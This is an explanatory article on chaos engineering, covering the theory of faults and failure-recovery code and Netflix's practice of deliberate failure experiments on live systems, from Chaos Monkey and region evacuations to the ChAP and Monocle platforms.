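# Chaos engineering: causing failures on purpose in live systems, and whether AI has an equivalent

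## Why engineers cause failures on purpose

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a running computer system to see whether the whole keeps working. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) set out its principles in *Chaos Engineering*, drawing on their work at the video-streaming company Netflix. By 2016, when the article first appeared, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were doing similar things. The practice is used mainly in distributed systems, in which many computers share the work over a network and some part is often out of order. These systems have many safeguards for surviving the loss of a part, but the safeguards run only when something else has already gone wrong, so a defect in them can go unnoticed for years. Causing a small failure at a chosen time, with engineers watching, may reveal the defect before an accident does. AI raises a harder version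 of the problem because some of the failures worth studying may be too dangerous to cause at full strength.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), gives the standard definitions. A fault is the cause of the trouble, such as a programming mistake, a dead disk or a wrong setting. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure happens when users receive incorrect service. Many errors never cause a failure, because nothing uses the damaged state or because other code corrects it. A fault that has not yet produced an error is called dormant, though practitioners prefer the word latent.

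An outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001 shows all three. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes what happened. A team had added shipping speeds to every product on the site. The data was in a supply-chain database that could not keep up with the site's traffic, so the team gave each web server a cache, a separate process that held copies of the database's answers. They also planned for each web server to query the database directly if its cache failed.

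The fault was the provision for web servers to query the database directly when a cache failed. The caches existed because the database could not handle that traffic. The fault did no harm for months, until all the caches went down at around the same time. Every web server then queried the database, and it locked up. The error was that web server processes across the site were stuck waiting for a reply. The failure was that no page loaded, and Amazon's warehouses stopped worldwide because they depended on the same database. Without the provision, the pages would only have been missing shipping speeds.

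Which of the three words applies depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The collapse of the caches was a failure to whoever looked after them, but it was a fault within the website as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues describe long chains of this kind, in which each component's failure becomes a fault in the larger system that contains it.

### Recovery machinery, and why it rots

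The oldest protection is redundancy, which means keeping spare copies of a part, and it works well as long as the copies don't fail together. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides on industrial safety equipment by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives an example with three identical components, of which two must work. If a tenth of all failures hit every component at once, those shared failures cause about 87% of the system's downtime. The same kind of failure occurred in software when Amazon's caches all went down together.

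Other protections determine what a program does when another program doesn't respond. A timeout limits how long the caller waits. A retry repeats the request. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* lists both among Amazon's three essential tools, along with backoff, which lengthens the pause between successive retries. Failover sends the work to a healthy copy of the same component or site. A fallback uses another method to give the user something simpler. For example, if the Netflix service that records where a viewer stopped goes down, the film can start from the beginning.

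Any of these can make matters worse. Retries add traffic to a system that may already be overloaded, and AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that such a retry storm can grow into full system failure. The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) describes how timeouts can keep a slow system busy with useless work. The system finishes each request after the caller has given up, the callers send more requests, and it keeps running at full speed, producing answers that nobody is waiting for. It can stay that way until someone intervenes.

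Engineers might catch such defects quickly if they saw the machinery at work, but they usually don't see it. When one of three redundant copies fails, users notice nothing, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spares. Meanwhile, the software around the recovery code changes. Gabrielson observes that by the time the code finally runs, the people who wrote it have probably forgotten how it worked.

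*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported since 2010 in five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The researchers read the discussion, logs and code for each failure and reproduced 73 by hand. They classed 48 as catastrophic because all or most users had lost normal access or their data. In 44 of those 48 (92%), the software detected and signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but then handled it incorrectly. Mishandled errors played a part in only 25% of the other 150 failures.

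Much of this error-handling code was bad. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, it ignored the error or only wrote it to a log. One MapReduce handler that contained a log message and the comment "TODO" took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple testing of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. They then wrote a program to look for the crudest of these mistakes. It found 121 new bugs in nine systems, as well as five empty handlers in its own code.

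The researchers point out that error handlers that work generate no failure reports, so the 92% does not measure how many handlers are broken. Nearly half of the catastrophic cases, 21 of 48, came from HBase. The sample came from bug trackers, where configuration mistakes are less likely to appear. An older study they cite, of IBM's MVS operating system in the late 1980s, attributed 36% of high-impact failures to faulty recovery. The share evidently varies widely between systems, but even 36% is large for code that hardly ever runs.

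### The arithmetic of a broken backup

Suppose that a backup breaks at random, at a constant rate λ, and that nobody can tell until someone tries it. Engineers test it at intervals of T and repair whatever they find. At time t after a test, the chance that the backup has already broken is 1 − e^(−λt). The average of this over the whole interval is the share of time for which the backup is useless:

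U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, U is close to λT/2. The chance of a break within the interval is then about λT, and a break at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand derive the formula for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, and HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, takes the short version from an international standard. For a backup that breaks on average once in two years, so that λ is 0.5 a year, the results are these:

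| Time between tests | Share of time broken (exact) | λT/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 63% | 125% |
| One year | 21% | 25% |
| Three months | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The short version gives an impossible 125% because it holds only for small λT. The middle column gives the chance that there is no working backup if the main system fails at a random moment. Testing monthly instead of yearly cuts that chance by a factor of ten, even though the backup breaks just as often.

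The calculation assumes that the test detects every break, that repair is immediate and that the test does no harm. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control equipment, adds a term for breaks that the test misses, which stay hidden for the life of the equipment. If a monthly test misses one break in ten and the backup stays in service for five years, the 2% becomes about 14%. If each repair takes a week, that adds about one percentage point. A monthly test that takes the backup out of service for a day adds more than three points. Running the same test weekly would leave the backup unavailable about 15% of the time, so testing more often is not always better. These figures exclude the harm done if a test brings down the main service.

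Amazon tries to push T towards zero. Gabrielson reports that the company almost never uses fallbacks now, and that when a service needs one, engineers exercise it as often as possible in production, the live system that serves real users. Ideally the service runs both the main route and the fallback all the time and picks between their answers at random, so that neither is rarely used.

### From fault injection to chaos engineering

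Fault injection, the deliberate introduction of a fault to observe how a system responds, is much older than cloud computing. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (Monperrus, 2017) describes a 1975 proposal by the computer scientists Yau and Cheung to insert fake "ghost planes" into an air traffic control system. If the software and human controllers landed all of them safely, people would have good reason to trust the system. According to the same paper, the idea of injecting faults into live systems then remained almost invisible for decades. Testers usually injected faults offline, where they could slow a program down heavily or inspect a processor's registers, which a live service would seldom allow (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018, *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling*).

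Basiri and colleagues begin their article with a 1985 remark by the computer scientist Jim Gray that a system stays up longer if its owners choose well-tried components and then "leave it alone". Netflix could not do that, because its engineers were changing the live system hundreds of times a day. The company already ran Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours. The article generalises from this and other exercises and defines chaos engineering as the discipline of running experiments on a distributed system to "build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production".

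Chaos engineering has four principles. The first is to build each hypothesis around the steady state, a measurable output that shows the system is working normally. Netflix uses the number of videos that users start per second, which follows a predictable daily curve. A measure such as processor load would be unsuitable because it can rise without any user noticing. The second principle is to vary real-world events, such as server failures, full disks, slow networks and invalid data from other programs. The third is to experiment in production. The fourth is to automate the experiments and keep repeating them, because every change to the system makes the last result a little less reliable.

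A single experiment has four steps, which the article illustrates with the service that stores viewers' stopping points:

1. Define the steady state, here the rate of video starts.
2. Hypothesise that it will stay the same in two groups drawn from a small percentage of users, a control group and an experimental group.
3. Introduce the fault, by making every request to the service fail for the experimental group only.
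4. Look for a difference between the groups that would disprove the hypothesis.

If the engineers see no difference, they can be somewhat more confident in the fallback; otherwise, they have found a weakness while it affects few people.

### The case for production, and its price

Basiri and colleagues argue for experimenting on the live system because nobody could build a full copy of Netflix, and even a complete one would differ from the original in ways that matter, such as how simulated users behave. They are looking for faults that arise between services. In one example from Netflix, a service returned a temporary error, a cache stored it as a valid response, and other programs then received the error from the cache. Separate tests of the service and the cache could easily miss this fault.

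They also cite the 92% figure, but the rest of the study it comes from supports their case less well than that figure does. Yuan and colleagues found that 98% of the failures they studied could occur on three machines or fewer, and that a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, could reproduce 77%. They recommend starting from each error handler and writing a test that reaches it, which they suspect would work better than injecting faults at random. Hadoop's developers had already been injecting errors for some time, and the failures in the sample are probably the ones that this testing missed.

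Reproducing a failure is easier than finding it, though. Most of the 198 failures needed more than one event to trigger them, usually in a particular order, and 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. A developer who knows the sequence can replay it on a laptop, but real traffic produces sequences that no developer thought of. It probably makes sense to test the handlers first, since that takes little effort, and to keep production experiments for interactions between services and behaviour under real load, which those tests cannot reach.

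Production experiments can hurt real users. Zhang and colleagues list corrupted data, degraded service and financial loss among the risks. Monperrus argues that engineers must weigh the failures they cause against the ones they prevent, and he considers this balance the main thing to measure. Netflix's main safeguard is to limit the blast radius, the largest share of users or systems that an experiment can harm. Netflix confines a fault to some users, stops early if internal measurements look bad, and simulates events too large to cause.

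That safeguard can also hide faults, as Amazon's outage shows. If engineers had switched off the cache on one web server in a hundred, the database would very likely have handled the extra queries and the experiment would have passed. Gabrielson says that simulating a cache failure would not have revealed the problem, because it took failures on many machines at once. If a fault depends on load, a small enough experiment will never detect it, even if engineers run it every day.

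## Chaos Monkey and region evacuations at Netflix

In August 2008, a corrupt database stopped Netflix, then still mainly a DVD-rental business, from shipping any DVDs for three days. The software engineering magazine Increment traces the damage to an update Netflix had made to its disks' built-in software. Adrian Cockcroft, Netflix's cloud architect, told the magazine ;login: in 2012 that the company realised it needed large spare data centres. It could not predict how much capacity its growing streaming business would use, or where, so it rented computers from AWS instead. Netflix moved some internal work to AWS in 2009 and its first customer-facing services in early 2010.

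A server rented from AWS was more likely to disappear than one of Netflix's own. In *5 Lessons We've Learned Using AWS* (2010), Netflix's John Ciancutti admits that he knew this in advance but had not thought through what it meant for the software. In Netflix's own data centres, for example, a program could keep the details of a customer's visit in one server's memory, because that server would very rarely fail. Chaos Monkey, one of the first systems Netflix's engineers built on AWS, shut down servers at random so that any software still relying on one particular server would fail early, while the company was still moving to AWS.

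### How Chaos Monkey chooses a server

Netflix published Chaos Monkey's code in 2012 and a second version in 2016, which The Register (2016) credits with better scheduling. Version 2 uses Spinnaker, Netflix's program for installing software on its servers, to find what is running where. According to InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016), using Spinnaker also lets Chaos Monkey work on other companies' clouds, such as Google's and Microsoft's.

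Chaos Monkey works on groups of servers. Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker* explains that a team can treat its whole application as one group or use the smaller sets it has already divided the application into, and can exempt some of them. Only groups listed as enabled in Spinnaker are eligible. Each weekday, the program makes a random draw for each eligible group, like tossing a weighted coin, to decide whether to shut down a server. If it decides to, it picks one at random and shuts it down at a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m.

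The team doesn't set the weight of the coin directly. It chooses μ, the average number of working days it wants between terminations. In its documentation for version 2, Netflix derives the daily probability p from that. If each day's draw is independent, the chance that the next termination comes on the nth working day is

P(X = n) = (1 − p)^(n−1) × p

The average of this distribution is 1/p, so the program sets p = 1/μ. A team that wants an average of one termination a week chooses μ = 5, which gives a probability of 1/5 each workday. The chance of a working week without a termination is then 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the chance of two such weeks in a row is about 11%. The default is μ = 2, which gives a probability of 1/2 each workday and roughly 130 terminations a year for each group.

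Teams can also set a minimum gap between terminations, which makes the true average gap longer than μ. If μ is five working days and the minimum gap is three, no termination can happen on the first two days after the last one, so the average rises to seven. Netflix doesn't correct for this because it thinks the extra mathematics isn't worth the trouble.

Because the rate applies to a group, how often Chaos Monkey shuts down each server depends on the size of the group. At the default setting, a service with 100 servers loses any given one about once in 200 working days, while a service with two servers loses half its capacity every other working day. The program therefore most disrupts services with few spare servers, which are also the most likely to have a problem.

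Choosing the days at random keeps teams from preparing for a test, but it also leaves new defects hidden for longer on average. If engineers shut down a server every fifth working day, a new defect would stay hidden for an average of two and a half working days. With random draws at the same average rate, it would stay hidden for about four and a half, because some gaps between shutdowns are long and a defect is more likely to appear during a long one.

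The program runs in working hours so that engineers are there to repair whatever breaks. In 2011, Yury Izrailevsky and Ariel Tseitlin of Netflix compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon, to find out whether the spare has air in it and whether you remember how to fit it before you need it on the motorway at night. However, Netflix engineer Amjith Ramanujam wrote in *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat* (2018) that Netflix is usually busiest between 6 and 9 in the evening, so Chaos Monkey does not remove servers at peak load for viewers in the engineers' own time zone.

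### Making failure ordinary

Chaos Monkey finds defects, but Netflix mainly wanted it to change what engineers built. Suppose a team has ten servers and each fails once in five years. The team will see a failure about every six months, perhaps at night, and an engineer who didn't prepare for it will often have moved on by then. With Chaos Monkey at its default setting, the same team sees a failure every two working days, so engineers have to prepare for losing a server to get the service working at all. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) similarly says that engineers would build services that survived server failures if they expected them.

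Basiri and colleagues, who worked on the company's chaos team, report that all Netflix engineers came to design for this routinely. Hochstein, one of those colleagues, recalls in his 2018 talk *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses of this kind by the time he joined. After that, it mostly kept new services from reintroducing them.

Some evidence comes from an accidental case outside Netflix. Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*, a 2011 blog post by the programmer Jeff Atwood, describes a fault at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Every few days one of its web servers stopped responding, and for months nobody could find out why. Meanwhile, the team added a second server wherever one had been doing an essential job alone, wrote fallbacks and removed dependencies. Atwood concluded that the fault had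 helped them. He gives no figures for outages before and after, but the team made these changes without being told to, as Netflix expected its own engineers to do.

### Losing a whole zone

AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as US-East in Virginia, and each region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can stand in for one another. On 21 April 2011 a large outage began in US-East. It mainly involved some of the storage volumes that customers attach to their servers, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011). Several well-known websites went down. Atwood noticed that Netflix stayed up, and he credited Chaos Monkey.

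By then Netflix had rehearsed the loss of single servers but had not planned for the loss of a zone. Moving to other zones was a slow, error-prone manual process, according to the blog Prometheus Reconsidered (2011), which summarised the company's own account. Chaos Monkey may have helped, but so did people doing something they had not practised. Brett, a contributor to a mailing list for network operators, objected that many badly designed services had survived simply because they were in another region. That is unlikely to explain Netflix's survival, given its account of switching zones. The objection is still a good reason not to treat survival as proof of good design, and the outside evidence here is little more than Netflix's absence from a list.

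Three months later, Izrailevsky and Tseitlin announced a "Simian Army" of further programs. Latency Monkey would delay replies between services, and Chaos Gorilla would simulate the loss of an entire zone. Others would look for servers that were unhealthy, unused, insecure or badly set up. They admitted that much of the army was still "an aspiration", and some of it seems to have remained one. Hochstein says that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he arrived, and that Latency Monkey was too dangerous.

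A zone failed during a storm on 29 June 2012, and Netflix had problems across the Americas for about three hours. Orzell and Tseitlin (2012) recall in *Lessons Netflix Learned From The AWS Storm* that this surprised the company, which had come through earlier zone outages with little harm. Netflix's own recovery systems were partly the cause. The company explained, in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), that its internal load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, failed to remove the dead servers from its list and kept sending them traffic. Requests to the dead zone also hung instead of failing at once. Killing servers one at a time would be unlikely to reveal either problem. This is Netflix's own account, but it is easier to believe than most because the company was explaining its own mistake. When AWS had another outage that October, Edberg and Tseitlin (2012), who also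 worked at Netflix, judged that the company had weathered it "quite well".

### Christmas Eve 2012

The outage that changed Netflix's plans began at 12:24 p.m. Pacific time on 24 December 2012. Someone at AWS ran a maintenance process on the wrong data and deleted records that AWS's load balancers in US-East needed. These balancers carried requests from customers' devices to Netflix. Netflix's servers were healthy, but the company's *Isthmus* (2013) explains that traffic from many users was not reaching them.

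At the worst point, only 6.8% of Amazon's load balancers were down, according to The Register (2013). Engadget's *Netflix clues viewers in on Christmas Eve service outage* (2012) reported that Netflix used hundreds of them and only "a handful" failed. But Netflix had divided its balancers by type of device, so one could not take over for another, and losing a few could cut off everyone with a particular kind of television. The outage mostly affected televisions and devices connected to them in the United States, Canada and Latin America. It did not affect viewers in Britain, Ireland or the Nordic countries.

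Netflix had rehearsed nothing that could have helped much. Chaos Monkey tests how Netflix copes with losing servers, but its servers were working. Moving to another zone would not have helped, because load balancers had failed across all the zones. That left moving to another region, which Netflix had only begun to investigate in 2012, according to a company statement quoted in TV Technology's *Amazon’s cloud outages causing concern*.

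The Christmas Eve outage is the best documented of the outages, since Amazon published its own account and the press covered it widely, but the sources disagree about how bad it was. Ramanujam, writing more than five years later, says it lasted seven hours and that no traffic into US-East reached Netflix's services. *A Closer Look At The Christmas Eve Outage* (Cockcroft, 2012), written at the time, describes a partial outage that spread during the afternoon, which fits better with the small number of load balancers that failed.

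### Chaos Kong

Netflix spent the following year making it possible to move its traffic out of a region. By December 2013 it was serving American users from more than one region at the same time (Meshenberg, Gopalani and Kosewski, 2013, *Active-Active for Multi-Regional Resiliency*). It then began to practise evacuating regions, in exercises called Chaos Kong.

Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so in a Chaos Kong exercise its engineers simulate losing one by redirecting its users' requests to the others. They watch the total rate of video starts, Netflix's usual steady-state measure. In a chart that Netflix published in 2015, covering eight hours around one exercise, traffic in the western region falls away, traffic in the east rises by a corresponding amount, and the total hardly changes. The engineers later move the users back. Basiri and colleagues say that Netflix ran these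 exercises once a month.

An evacuation of this kind tests whether the remaining regions can carry the load, which is a large part of the problem. It is a weaker test of what happens when the evacuated region is actually broken. If a service in the east depends on something in the west without anyone knowing, the exercise will still pass, because the west is running. The evacuation itself may also depend on the region that users are leaving. In the procedure Ramanujam describes, forwarding servers in the troubled region pass requests to healthy regions until each device picks up the new address. Those servers work in a drill, but on Christmas Eve 2012 many requests would probably never have reached them.

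### The outages of 2014 and 2015

In September 2014 AWS had to restart about a tenth of its machines at short notice. Many of them held Netflix's data in Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines. Netflix had practised for almost exactly this by running Chaos Monkey on its live Cassandra machines the year before. Netflix's *Introducing Chaos to C* (2013) describes how it relied on those copies, close monitoring and software that repaired failures automatically.

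Of more than 2,700 Cassandra machines, 218 restarted and 22 of those did not come back. Netflix (2014) reported that its software detected the 22 and replaced them with little human help. Christos Kalantzis, who managed the database engineers, recalled feeling ill when he saw the list of machines, until he remembered the Chaos Monkey exercises. InfoQ (2014) repeated the company's figures and its claim of no downtime that weekend, and asked why Netflix had not moved its data to unaffected machines beforehand. Bruce Wong, who managed chaos engineering at Netflix, replied that the company had looked into this with AWS and found it impossible.

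This is the clearest recorded success, because the natural fault closely resembled the rehearsed one and the software had to repair real losses. It was also larger than any rehearsal, with about 8% of the machines restarting within days. But Netflix had warning, and its whole database team was on alert. Cassandra's designers also built it to survive the loss of machines, so a company that had never practised might also have avoided downtime. Nobody outside Netflix seems to have checked the claim that there was none.

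The kind of outage that Chaos Kong had prepared Netflix for came on 20 September 2015. A brief network fault disrupted DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in US-East, and more than 20 other AWS services that relied on it also failed. ITPro's *AWS outage cuts off Netflix, Medium, Reddit and others* quotes an Amazon statement that the serious errors lasted from 2:13 to 7:10 a.m. Pacific time. Netflix moved its traffic out of the region. In its 2015 post, it acknowledged "a brief availability blip" and credited Chaos Kong with preventing anything worse.

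Darrow (2015) wrote that day, in *Amazon cloud snafu impacts Netflix, other sites on Sunday*, that some people apparently could not watch Netflix, although it was working for her. ITPro also mentions complaints from viewers. These reports are consistent with either a short interruption or a longer one that affected fewer people, and Netflix gave no figure for the duration or the number of people affected. The timing also helped Netflix. It was early on a Sunday morning in the eastern United States, well away from the evening peak, so the other regions had less traffic to absorb.

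The claim that Chaos Kong made the difference comes from the team that ran it. A comparison with Christmas Eve 2012 can't confirm the claim, because Netflix had since gained both somewhere to send its traffic and practice in sending it there. The practice probably mattered, because unpractised failovers have a poor record. Amazon's April 2011 outage grew partly because nobody had tested a failover under full load, according to Rik Farrow, who interviewed Cockcroft for ;login:.

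### From 45 minutes to seven

In February 2016 Netflix said that outages had become rarer since it moved to the cloud and that its service was available nearly 99.99% of the time (Fortune, 2016). At 99.99% availability, a service is down for less than 53 minutes a year. Hochstein's 2018 slides give 99.95%, apparently for the same measure, which would allow more than four hours. Netflix had also replaced most of its technology in those years, so the improvement can't be attributed to drills alone.

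An evacuation still took about 45 minutes on a good day, so a single regional failure could use up most of the 53 minutes for the people in that region. According to Ramanujam, engineers first had to notice that video starts had dropped below the level of the previous day and week. They then started extra servers in the healthy regions, forwarded a little traffic there, increased it gradually, and finally changed the internet address records so that devices went to the new region directly. Waiting for the extra servers to start and warm up took about 35 of the 45 minutes.

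Netflix was already paying for that spare capacity. Its engineers began keeping enough reserve servers running for each service, without sending them traffic. Adding these servers to the live system took about four minutes, which cut the whole evacuation to seven minutes at no extra infrastructure cost, according to Ramanujam. The engineers also stopped moving traffic gradually. Moving it gradually had given each service time to add more servers if the demand forecast was too low, so the faster method probably depends more on an accurate forecast.

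Netflix also came to use evacuations for more ordinary problems, such as faulty software updates. It installs new software in one region at a time, so if an update goes wrong, engineers can move users to other regions and look for the cause afterwards. Blohowiak (2018) recalls in *Availability, Latency, and Cost* that a failover used to need everyone's attention, including vice-presidents', but had become routine and usually ended with a short email saying all was well. This resembles Amazon's rule of using a fallback as often as possible. In 2018 Netflix had the capacity to evacuate only one region at a time, and it avoided doing so when the problem would follow the users, as a flood of hostile traffic would. By 2025 it was running four regions, and *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, 2025) lists partial and complete failovers among its ways of coping with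 sudden surges in demand.

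## Netflix's automated failure experiments on live traffic

Chaos Monkey removes one server, and Chaos Kong moves all traffic out of a region. Many failures fall between those two scales. All of a service's servers may be running while the service returns errors or responds slowly, often because its team has just deployed bad code. By the mid-2010s, Netflix ran on hundreds of services that called one another over a network, and viewers could do without many of them as long as the fallbacks worked.

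In 2014 Netflix announced a tool for testing fallbacks, called Failure Injection Testing, or FIT. FIT works inside the program that calls another service, where it can make the call return an error or delay it. An engineer can limit the fault to one customer's account, which is enough to check a fallback on one device. But Hochstein says some problems appear only when many calls fail together, so Netflix also used FIT on larger groups. His example is 10% of customer traffic. He explains that a fault has to be large enough for its effect to be noticeable, but that making it too large hurts customers needlessly. In LaunchDarkly's *Testing in Production the Netflix Way*, a Netflix engineer recalls that people used to start an experiment, cross their fingers and watch the graphs together.

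The most important graph showed video starts, Netflix's usual steady-state measure, which its engineers call stream starts per second (SPS). Netflix's *SPS* (2015) reports that each region has its own daily cycle, with extra daytime viewing on holidays, and that Netflix can predict the number reliably. However, a fault that affects 1% of users can lower the total by only about 1%, so a 1% error in the prediction would hide it. The Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP, avoids this problem by comparing the affected users with another 1% of users at the same time, so that anything that changes viewing in general changes both groups alike.

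### One experiment from start to finish

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes ChAP, which a team of one to four engineers built in about three years. The paper's example uses bookmarks, the service that stores where viewers stopped watching. The hypothesis is again that people can still start videos when bookmarks fails. The experiment observes API, a service that calls bookmarks on the viewer's behalf and runs on 180 servers in the example.

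An engineer tells ChAP which calls should fail, which service to watch and what share of users to include. ChAP then builds two small copies of the API cluster, one for the control group and one for the experimental group. For a 1 per cent share of a 180-server cluster, each copy has two servers, rounded up from 1.8. ChAP copies the cluster's current settings before starting the new servers, so they begin with the same configuration. The copies have network names that no other service uses, so at first they receive no traffic.

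Next, ChAP starts a monitoring job that counts successful and failed video starts in each group and reports to ChAP once a second, with a delay of a few seconds. Netflix's ordinary measurements are reliable only after about five minutes, a long time if viewers are seeing a broken screen.

The experiment begins at Zuul, the gateway for every request from a Netflix device. Zuul picks 1% of active users at random for the control group and another 1% for the experimental group, and it adds a label to each of their requests. The label routes API calls from the control group to the first copy of API and those from the experimental group to the second. For the experimental group, it also carries an instruction to fail any call to bookmarks. The label travels with the request from service to service, so when the second copy tries to call bookmarks, FIT reads the instruction and returns an error,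 while the bookmarks service keeps running for everyone else.

Hochstein says the "big idea" of ChAP is that each user stays in one group throughout the experiment. If Zuul assigned each request to a group separately, someone whose film didn't start could press play again and reach a healthy server, where it would start. The results would then barely show the harm.

The separate copies also make the effects of a failure easier to see. If the 1% of experimental users shared the main cluster, their failed calls would be spread over 180 servers and put little strain on any of them. On two servers of their own, every call to bookmarks fails, as it would in a real outage. If the servers then run out of memory or get stuck waiting, engineers can see it clearly, and the other users are on different machines. The imitation isn't exact, because two servers are slightly more than 1% of users need,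 so each does about 10% less work than a server in the main cluster.

This partly solves the problem with Amazon's caches, where a small experiment would have missed a fault that depended on load. ChAP reproduces the full effect on the service that makes the failing calls, but not on services further along the chain. *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017) describes a chain of three services that shows the difference. Service A normally calls B, and B calls C. When C becomes overloaded, it returns errors to B. B's fallback is broken, so B returns errors to A. A then falls back to calling C directly, which adds to C's load and causes an outage. Basiri and colleagues hoped that ChAP would find such faults. It could show that B's fallback was broken, but in their example of an experiment the engineer diverts only 0.3% of traffic, half of it to the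 control group, so the extra calls would barely increase the load on C.

While the experiment runs, the engineer can watch video starts, as reported by both the servers and the viewers' devices, and the load, speed and error rate of the two copies. When it ends, ChAP stops the labelling and deletes the copies. Kayenta, a Netflix program that checks whether a new version of software is worse than the old one, then compares the two sets of measurements. It uses non-parametric tests, which don't assume a particular distribution such as the bell curve, to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. In one real experiment shown in the LaunchDarkly talk, the groups received equal traffic but their SPS lines diverged clearly.

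### How Netflix limits the harm

ChAP has four main safety limits. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work. ChAP stops an experiment early if too many of the people in it can't watch videos. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of the three Amazon regions that Netflix used at the time. No experiment runs during a failover, when Netflix moves traffic out of a region, because this breaks ChAP's assumptions about how much traffic each region receives.

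The automatic stop uses the fast count of video starts and a cruder test than Kayenta's. Hochstein says it reacts in less than five minutes. If every video start failed for the 1% of users in the experiment, they would lose a few minutes of viewing, which would do much less harm than an ordinary outage.

The fault-injection code is also a hazard, because it sits in libraries that all of Netflix's Java programs share. Hochstein shows an error log from when FIT hit a bug while deciding whether to inject a fault. He concludes that safety features add complexity and that such code needs very good tests of its own.

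Some of the limits also rule out conditions that engineers might most want to test. Like Chaos Monkey, ChAP runs only during office hours, so it misses the evening peak. It is also not allowed to run when a region has just taken in another region's viewers and has less spare capacity than usual. ChAP therefore cannot show whether a fallback that works on a Tuesday morning would also work during an evacuation.

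### How Monocle chooses experiments

Netflix first offered ChAP as a self-service tool, but few teams used it regularly. Ali Basiri, a Netflix engineer, told the software conference QCon (2017) that advising teams individually had been useful but "didn't scale well across the organization". Hochstein reports that even the teams his group had worked with closely did not adopt ChAP afterwards. The 2019 paper attributes this partly to the complexity of experimenting on live viewers, which remains even when the interface is simple. So the chaos team wrote Monocle, a program that designs and schedules experiments for services whose owners haven't asked for any.

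Monocle first collects what it can about each service's dependencies on other services. It distinguishes two kinds, RPC clients and Hystrix commands. An RPC (remote procedure call) client is code that sends a request to another service and waits for the reply. A Hystrix command, from Netflix's Hystrix library, is a wrapper around something that might fail, often an RPC client. The command sets a timeout and can supply a fallback. Monocle records how often requests use each dependency, how long replies take, how many retries occur and whether a fallback exists.

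By putting this information on one screen, Basiri and colleagues found several mismatched timeouts without causing any failures. For instance, Monocle might warn that a Hystrix command times out after 1,000 milliseconds although the client inside it could keep trying for 4,000. That may be acceptable for an unimportant call, but the team should know about it.

For each dependency, Monocle can generate three experiments. One makes the call fail. Another slows it to just under its timeout, by adding roughly the difference between the timeout and the time within which 99% of calls normally finish. The third slows it past the timeout. Since there are far more possible experiments than there is time for, Monocle ranks them with two formulas, the first of which estimates how much harm a faulty dependency could do:

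criticality = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × connections

The type is 100 for a Hystrix command and 1 for an RPC client, because the team wants to check the fallbacks first. Traffic depends on the largest share of incoming requests that used the dependency in the past week. It is 1,000 for a share of 10% or more, 100 for at least 1%, 10 for at least 0.1% and zero below that. Connections are the number of clients inside a command, or the number of commands around a client. The second formula ranks the experiments themselves:

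priority = criticality × safety × weight

Safety is +1 if Monocle's rules class the experiment as safe and −1 if they don't. The weight is 3 for making the call fail, 2 for slowing it within the timeout and 1 for slowing it past the timeout. Here are two invented dependencies, both of which Monocle classes as safe:

| | Hystrix command, made to fail | RPC client, slowed within its timeout |
|---|---|---|
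| Type | 100 | 1 |
| Traffic | 50% of requests: 1,000 | 5% of requests: 100 |
| 1 + retries | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Connections | 1 | 2 |
| Criticality | 200,000 | 600 |
| Safety | +1 | +1 |
| Weight | 3 | 2 |
| Priority | 600,000 | 1,200 |

The command ranks first by a factor of 500, mostly because of its type. The factors are rough judgements, and small changes near a boundary can greatly change the score. For example, a dependency used by 9.9% of requests scores a tenth as high as one used by 10%.

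If the command in the table had no fallback, its safety score would be −1 and its priority would be negative. Monocle runs only experiments with a positive score. It also excludes a dependency if its data is out of date, if it is on an exclusion list, if its RPC client is not wrapped in a Hystrix command, or if an engineer has noted that losing it stops people from watching, downloading, logging in or signing up. Monocle also does not slow calls that have both no fallback and a badly set timeout.

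Monocle therefore runs only experiments that it predicts the system will pass. If everybody already knows that a service has no fallback, breaking it on live traffic would annoy viewers and teach the engineers nothing, so they should write the fallback instead. An experiment is worth running when there is evidence that the system is safe but that evidence might be wrong, because a failure then corrects a mistaken belief.

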